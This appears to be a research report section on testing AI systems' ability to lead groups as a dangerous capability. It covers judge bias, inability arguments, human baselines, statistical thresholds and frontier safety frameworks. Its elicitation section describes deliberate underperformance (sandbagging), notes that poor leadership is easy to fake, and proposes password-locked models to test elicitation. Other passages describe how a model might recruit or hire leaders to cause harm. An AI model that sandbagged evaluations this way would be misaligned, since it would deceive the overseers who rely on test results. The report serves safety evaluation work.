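When experts disagree, testers can record the disagreement in the answer key. The script concordance test, a format from medical education, gives partial credit for answers that only some experts chose. If six of ten experts would postpone a delivery, three would split it and one would cancel it, the answers earn 1, 3/6 and 1/6 points respectively. *ER-Reason* (2025) uses questions in this style to test language models on emergency medicine, but a third physician settles disagreements between two others, so the answer key doesn't show how their opinions differed.

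*AcuityBench* (2026) keeps the spread of physicians' answers for 217 cases in which it was unclear how urgently a patient needed care. The physicians agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Every language model's answers were less spread out than the physicians', so a panel of model judges could understate how much experts disagree.

A key of this kind stops testers from treating a minority view as a mistake, but they can't use it to determine whether the minority is right. Like the key of a situational judgment test, it also gives no credit for an idea that no expert thought of.

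### Agreement in recent evaluations

*JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the medical benchmark HealthBench for Japan. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinicians graded answers about cancer cases.

| Evaluation | What the experts judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Idea2Plan* | Yes-or-no questions about research plans | 88% | 0.77 |
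| HealthBench | Whether a health answer meets a criterion | 78% | 0.38 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | The same, for a Japanese version | – | 0.51 |
| Cancer care | Answers about cancer cases, on three dimensions | 69–78% | – |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% | 0.42 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Quality of business ideas | – | Often near 0 |

The values for HealthBench and GDPval in the last column are calculated from published rates, assuming for GDPval that chance would produce 50 percent agreement. Studies measure agreement in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, experts clearly agree much more about specific questions than about whether an idea is good.

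Plans for leading a group probably belong nearer the bottom of the table. Even GDPval's figure may be too high for them, because GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people. Some evidence from business suggests better agreement. In *BizSage* (2026), five raters with doctoral-level training scored business research reports with a reliability above 0.70. But the researchers chose reports that covered the full range of quality, and raters agree more easily when some of the work is obviously bad.

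Some evaluations can't report agreement between graders. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) assigned only one consultant to each response, so nobody knows whether another consultant would have given similar scores.

### Language models as judges of strategy

Language models can grade many more plans than experts can, and they often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the HealthBench check on a sample of the data and got almost the same result.

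*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked business models in two studies of 60 business models each. Single evaluations by language models were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts' rankings. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, the combined rankings drew on language models from five developers, playing different roles such as founder or investor.

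McCombs School of Business' *Need a Business Plan?* describes a study of plans entered in a competition, each scored by three to five investors and other judges. GPT's evaluations correlated more strongly with the judges' average than the judges' scores correlated with one another. This comparison favors GPT because an average is more reliable than one judge's score. If any two judges' scores correlate at 0.4, one judge's scores will correlate at about 0.54 with the average of four others. GPT was also reportedly better at predicting which plan would succeed, which is more impressive because success doesn't depend on the judges' opinions.

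Combining many models can't remove a bias they share. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) found that models favored fashionable strategies, such as differentiation and long-term thinking, whatever the company's situation. Levina (2026) reports that the pattern held across thousands of simulations. If models also have these preferences when they grade, a panel of them would probably overrate a fashionable plan and underrate a plain one that fits the situation.

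Model judges also tend to be lenient. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), they scored assessments of merchants' risk 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payments-industry experts did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam and gave scores similar to the examiners' for style, but missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. This was one exam and an old model, but a grader that judges style better than substance would be a serious problem for leadership tests.

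### Bias toward length and fluency

Language models write fluently even when their plans are poor, so graders who reward fluency will overrate bad plans. The clearest evidence of this bias comes from *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote each of 600 research ideas in several styles, such as a longer version and one with grander claims. The paper also tested versions with less substance or flawed logic. A judge should give the same score when only the style changes and a lower one when the substance gets worse.

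Across four general-purpose models, the judges gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50.4 percent of the time. They therefore missed about half of the differences, though this is not the same as guessing, because ties counted as failures. A plain version with good substance beat a worse idea in persuasive language 55.4 percent of the time. Restyling the ideas also replaced about 16 percent of a judge's top 30.

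Telling the judges to consider style did not reliably help. When they graded without background literature, the instruction made Qwen3.5-27B better at recognizing substance and DeepSeek-V3.2 worse. The judges were small or older models, so the best current models may do better. Human reviewers also found that about 7 percent of the style-only rewrites they checked had changed the substance.

Formatting can also sway model judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people who compared 30 pairs chose the formatted text 57 percent of the time, but that sample is too small for a precise comparison. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), however, the correlations between an answer's length and its score were weak, at most 0.15.

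Style can also reveal who wrote a plan. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Their automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. They connect this with evidence that models often favor their own answers.

### A blind format for plans

Testers could reduce these biases by transferring every plan to the same short form before grading. A person or a language model would copy what the plan says into fixed fields, using at most 15 words in each, and write "not stated" where the plan leaves something out. Someone else would then compare the form with the original and remove any additions. Plans by human managers would go through the same process, and graders would see only the forms.

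Suppose the planner knows all the constraints on reopening the flooded supermarket and writes: "Our people-first recovery strategy mobilizes world-class partners to deliver spotless floors by Monday evening. State-of-the-art freezers will be humming by 3 p.m. on Thursday, ready for a seamless frozen delivery at 8 a.m. on Friday and a triumphant reopening at noon."

| Field | Content of the plan |
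|---|---|
| Goal | Open the whole store by Friday noon |
| Task 1 | Clean the floors by Monday evening |
| Task 2 | Switch on the freezers by Thursday, 3 p.m. |
| Task 3 | Receive frozen food on Friday, 8 a.m. |
| Person responsible for each task | Not stated |
| What to do if a task is late | Not stated |

A constraint check immediately finds a violation. The store can't sell frozen food until the freezers have been cold for 24 hours, and by Friday noon they will have been on for only 21. A simple repair is to open at noon but keep the frozen section closed until the freezers are ready. A capable follower would probably suggest this, so giving the plan zero would understate what the group could achieve. Testers should record the violation and also have experts grade the repaired plan.

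A rubric might award one point each for a goal that others can check, a date for each task, a feasible order, a person responsible for each task and a response to delays. The repaired plan gets three points out of five. In a pairwise comparison with an experienced manager's plan, graders would notice the gaps more easily in the repaired plan, which marks them "not stated", than in the original prose.

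Five experts then estimate the chance that the repaired plan will open the store by Friday noon. They say 70, 65, 75, 70 and 20 percent, an average of 60. The fifth expert explains that this freezer contractor is usually late. The disagreement is about a fact rather than values, so testers can look up the contractor's record, show it to the experts and ask again. They can also simulate the plan with a punctual contractor and then with an unreliable one. If the store opens on time in 72 of 100 runs with the punctual contractor and in 24 of 100 with the unreliable one, the experts' different assumptions about the contractor could account for most of the gap between their forecasts.

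Testers should check that the format works before relying on it. They could convert a plain and an exaggerated version of the same plan and check that both get the same grade, then remove an essential task and check that the grade falls. Both checks are necessary because a judge could pass the first by giving every plan the same grade. In one setting, one of the judges that Ji and colleagues tested was almost unaffected by style, but only because it gave nearly every idea the same score.

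The format also removes clear and inspiring writing, which can help a leader get a group to act. Testers can measure this separately by giving followers the original plan and asking them what they are supposed to do.

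## Human baselines, danger thresholds and inability arguments

After testers grade a model's plans, assignments and results, the developer has to decide how low a score must be to count as evidence of safety. A danger threshold is the score above which the developer may no longer claim that the model lacks the ability. An inability argument also depends on other parts, so it can fail even if the threshold is well chosen.

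### The argument applied to leadership

Clymer and colleagues set out the usual inability argument as a series of claims. The first is that a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, has listed the strategies open to users and to the system itself and designed proxy tasks for them. The next are that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out its abilities, and that it will keep failing the tasks throughout its deployment. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it imitates.

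For leadership, the argument needs five premises:

1. The developer knows how the system could cause a catastrophe through people or other AI agents.
2. Each of these routes requires leadership ability above some level.
3. The test measures whether a system reaches that level.
4. The model scores below that level, even with the best elicitation.
5. This remains true throughout deployment.

Clymer's team considers inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expects them to stop working as systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the team's list.

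### Harmful routes and the leadership they require

Any red team will overlook some routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues accept this and suggest that a developer could test the system's planning to show that it is unlikely to devise a strategy the red team missed. That works less well for leadership, because a model that can't think of a harmful strategy itself might recruit followers who can and use their ideas.

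Goemans and colleagues offer a better reply. In their safety case, the developer starts with the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that fails at these is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. The developer also watches for unforeseen attacks after release and revises the safety case. For leadership, the easiest projects probably have well-paid followers whose tasks hardly depend on each other. It is easier to get 50 people to each run one errand without knowing its purpose than to keep five specialists working together for months.

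But errands like these require almost no leadership, so they are a counterexample to the second premise, and no leadership test can rule them out. The developer has to exclude them from the argument and guard against them another way, such as by limiting the system's access to money.

A system could also make up for poor leadership by hiring a good leader. A defender of the argument can reply that choosing this person and keeping them loyal also takes some leadership. Testers could measure this by letting the model pick one of several people to run a project on its behalf, then scoring what the project achieves. If it achieves a lot, the model's low scores for leading people directly don't matter.

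### Whether the test measures the right level

Test projects are harmless and forbid threats and lies, so they may require different skills from a harmful project. Nobody has shown that an AI leader's results with simulated followers predict its results with people.

A test can still support the argument without ranking leaders accurately, as long as it rarely gives a low score to a leader who would succeed. Testers can check this with people. Suppose 40 people have each led a long, demanding project to success, and all 40 score above the proposed threshold. Testers can then be 95 percent confident that the test would miss no more than about 7 percent of such leaders. If six of the 40 had scored below the threshold, the threshold would be too high.

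This check still isn't enough, because a model may fail for reasons that don't apply to people. For example, it might score badly because it forgets what it promised a follower last week, then do much better once it can keep notes.

### Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

For the fourth premise, the developer has to show that nobody could get much better performance out of the model. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best method for inability arguments. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence because reinforcement learning mainly strengthens successful behavior the model already tries.

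For leadership, the demonstrations could be messages from managers whose teams did well. But a good message for one follower may be bad for another, so a model could learn to write like these managers without learning when to say what. It might also be able to lead in ways that no human can demonstrate, such as holding private conversations with 100 followers at once. Testers should therefore also train the model with its team's results as the reward, give it a memory and planning software, and pay outside teams to improve its score. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly argues for conservative evaluations because outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the developer put into assessing the risk.

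A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Poor leadership is easy to fake, because a vague instruction or a late reply looks like ordinary bad management, and team results vary a lot anyway. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed" as an example of the lowest of three tiers of loss-of-control risk.

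Fine-tuning is the main defense here too. If brief training on good demonstrations makes the model lead well, it probably already had the ability. However, Clymer's team warns that sufficiently advanced systems might resist the training.

Testers can check how well they uncover hidden abilities by hiding one themselves. One team trains a copy of a capable model to lead badly unless its instructions contain a password. Another team, which doesn't know the password, tries to restore the copy's performance. If the second team fails, a low score from the same methods is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Success is encouraging, but a model that hides its ability on its own initiative may be harder to expose than one trained to hide it.

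Testers should also compare the model's scores with its record in ordinary use. If a model directs groups of coding agents well for paying customers but badly in a dangerous-capability test, it may be sandbagging, or the test may measure a different skill. The developer has to find out which before relying on the score.

### Changes during deployment

The fifth premise can fail even if the model never changes. A manager who has worked with the same people for a year has usually earned some trust and knows whom to ask for help. An AI system with a memory could build the same advantages, along with money and contacts it lacked during the test. Better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work, could also improve the system's performance. Clymer and colleagues expect scaffolding to keep improving and doubt that a red team will find the best version for any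 task.

The developer can respond by repeating the test and withdrawing the model if its score rises too far. This works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. As Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline, because other people have copies. A developer that publishes the weights therefore has to show that the model will remain unable to lead no matter what software and training others add later.

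Commercial use can provide a warning between tests. If businesses find that teams managed by the model now outperform teams managed by people, an old low score no longer supports the inability argument.

### Statistical upper bounds

If testers fix the model, the setup and the range of scenarios, repeated failures put an upper bound on the model's chance of success. This partly answers the more general objection that tests can show only what a model can do. The objection holds for prompts and tools that nobody has tried, and OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

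If the chance of success in each run is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 30 failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 percent. If the true chance were higher, 30 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

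A 5 percent chance of success per try is therefore compatible with 30 failures. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. The table shows how many failures testers would need to rule out such a result.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound for one try | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
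| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 14,900 | 0.02% | 1% |

Nobody could do this with realistic projects. If each run takes five followers 12 weeks, even 300 runs would require 18,000 weeks of work.

Testers can learn more from each run by scoring parts of the project. This also helps to establish what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety, the distance between what a system can do and what would be dangerous. Suppose a project has five stages, and the model completes each stage in 30 percent of runs that start with the earlier stages already finished. If the stages are independent, the model would complete the whole project in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of runs. Testers would need more than a thousand full runs without a success to establish a bound that low. Even at that rate, a model given 50 tries would have an 11 percent chance of succeeding at least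 once.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which may not be true. Suppose one project in ten is of a kind that a model has a 50 percent chance of leading successfully, and the model has no chance with the others. Its average chance is 5 percent. Fifty tries at the same randomly chosen project succeed at least once only about 10 percent of the time, because the model cannot succeed at nine projects in ten. Fifty tries at different projects bring the chance back to 92 percent. A system that can choose its projects is therefore much more dangerous than one that has to repeat a single project.

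Failed attempts at leading people are also riskier than failed attempts at solving a puzzle, because followers can tell others what happened. Suppose a system makes one attempt after another, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 10 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the whole effort. The system then succeeds at most about 34 percent of the time, however many attempts it plans. Running the attempts in parallel weakens this protection, since one may succeed before anyone reacts to another's failure.

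### Choosing a human baseline

A developer could compare the model with any of four groups of people.

| Baseline | How to sample it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| An average manager | Draw managers at random from the payrolls of employers in several industries | They are used to having an employer's authority behind them |
| A proven leader | Choose people whose randomly assigned teams beat predictions, then measure them with new teams | Such people are rare and expensive to find |
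| An organizer of volunteers | Draw from records of clubs, charities and campaigns, including those that have closed | Their followers usually care about the cause already |
| A person using the same AI tools | Give half of a random sample of managers the AI system as an assistant | The baseline rises whenever the AI improves |

To set a baseline for the average manager, testers should choose managers at random rather than ask for volunteers. They don't need a huge sample. With the same leader variance and noise as in the earlier shrinkage example, 50 managers who each lead six teams would give an average accurate to within about 0.18 SD.

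Choosing leaders for a human baseline by their past success partly selects for luck, so their average score should fall when they lead new teams. Testers who rely on the earlier scores instead of measuring the leaders again with new teams will set the baseline too high and make the model look less capable in comparison.

Organizers of volunteers are probably the best comparison for a system without formal authority or much money, because they can't dismiss anyone or withhold pay. Testers who recruit only from groups that still exist would leave out the organizers who failed. Testers should also give every leader the same followers and project, so that the organizers don't benefit from followers who already believe in their cause.

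A person using the same AI tools is the right comparison for the narrower question of whether the AI does more harm as the leader than as somebody's assistant. This baseline would be misleading as a danger threshold. Suppose that this year managers score 60 alone and 66 with an AI assistant, while the AI scores 50 as leader. Next year's AI scores 70 as leader, and managers who use it score 80. The AI still scores below assisted managers, but it now scores above managers working alone.

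Developers have avoided this problem in other areas by comparing their models with earlier technology. Google measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best models of 2023 as an example reference point. A human baseline for leadership should be fixed in the same way, using people without recent AI tools.

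The right baseline also depends on who would otherwise lead the harmful project. A criminal who already organizes people well gains little from an average AI leader, whereas a loner might gain a lot. Goemans and colleagues make a similar comparison for novice hackers. But an AI system that pursues a harmful goal of its own isn't replacing a human leader, so the danger depends on whether it leads well enough for the project to succeed, however it compares with people.

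### Why below-average leaders can be dangerous

A model that leads worse than the median manager could still be dangerous, so a developer who wants to argue that it is safe needs more than this comparison. A manager runs one project at a time, while a model can run many copies of itself, and only one of them has to succeed.

Suppose the median manager's projects average 60 points and the model's average 55, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A harmful project succeeds if it reaches 80. With one project, the manager has a 2.3 percent chance of success and the model has a 0.6 percent chance. But with 50 independent projects, the model has a 27 percent chance of at least one success, and with 500 it has a 96 percent chance.

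The danger threshold should therefore come from what the project requires and how many attempts a system could make:

highest acceptable average = result required − z × SD of results,

where z is the number of SDs that keeps the total chance of success below the chosen limit. The table uses a limit of 1 percent.

| Independent attempts | z | Highest acceptable average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 57 |
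| 50 | 3.54 | 45 |
| 500 | 4.11 | 39 |

The developer then has to lower the threshold to allow for better elicitation by outsiders and for progress before the next test. If these allowances are 6 and 5 points, the threshold for 50 attempts falls from 45 to 34. The developer should also compare the threshold with the upper end of the model's confidence interval, not just its average score.

To find the required result, testers can start from the risk model and design a harmless project with similar demands. They can then have people of widely varying ability lead it and see how well a group must do for the whole project to work. This is expensive, and the calculation depends on the far end of the bell curve, where the curve is least trustworthy. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they thought linking test results to a numerical risk would suggest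 more rigor than is currently possible. The numbers are still useful for showing that a threshold at the human median is far too high if the system can make many attempts.

The threshold also depends on whether the followers are humans or AIs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without anyone telling them to, so a developer needs a separate threshold for AI followers. That calculation should use a higher number of attempts, because AI followers are cheap and easy to copy.

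### Thresholds in current frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework that describes which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Google's sets a threshold for manipulation, but none of the documents compared here sets one for leading or coordinating groups.

| Document | Manipulation or persuasion | Leadership or coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | One "exploratory" critical level | No threshold |
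| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Removed from the framework | No threshold |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Covers the risk but sets no tiers | No threshold |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |

Google added its manipulation level in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The definition contains no numerical score. The company's evaluations include human participants (Axios, 2025, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). The level applies to people who interact with the model, so it could miss a system that organizes willing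 workers without changing anyone's beliefs.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the first framework's highest threshold for persuasion, which required a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns and investigating misuse. The blogger accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

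OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation, but the company writes that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations beforehand. Monitoring can catch a campaign of fake accounts on OpenAI's own service, but it would help less if somebody stole the model or if the followers received their instructions elsewhere. OpenAI's thresholds may also change soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds.

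Anthropic lists four thresholds in its policy: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Its separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds shows how a framework can miss leadership ability. A model reaches the threshold by replacing scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model that lacked the expertise but could persuade such a specialist to join the team would create much the same danger without reaching the threshold as worded.

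Some thresholds include coordination indirectly. Google has a critical level for systems that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, and Anthropic has a similar one for replacing all its research staff. Systems that did the work of whole teams would have to coordinate it somehow. But these levels are very high, and a harmful project might need much less.

### Whether a leadership threshold adds anything

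If leadership is only intelligence plus persuasion, thresholds for planning and persuasion would be enough, and they would be easier to check. Developers might also use an unreliable leadership test to excuse models that had already crossed the other thresholds.

A model could stay below both of the other thresholds and still lead dangerously well. It might be only moderately persuasive and copy an ordinary project plan, but pay its workers fairly and check every task every hour without getting tired. A test in which the model leads a group would detect the benefit of that persistence, which tests of single conversations and written plans would miss.

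The case for a leadership threshold is therefore much stronger if the threshold can only add safeguards. Under such a rule, a model that leads groups well in tests would need stronger protections even if its persuasion and planning scores were unremarkable. A model that leads badly would still be subject to the other thresholds, because many premises of an inability argument remain uncertain. The rule can also be used with imperfect tests, since a developer whose test underestimates a model would miss a warning but could not use the result to justify removing safeguards.

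A leadership threshold will be less useful if almost every model that crosses it has already crossed another danger threshold. Developers could check this by running leadership tests on models they have already assessed for persuasion and planning. If the leadership results never change which safeguards a model needs, they can drop the threshold and spend the money on better tests of the other two abilities.
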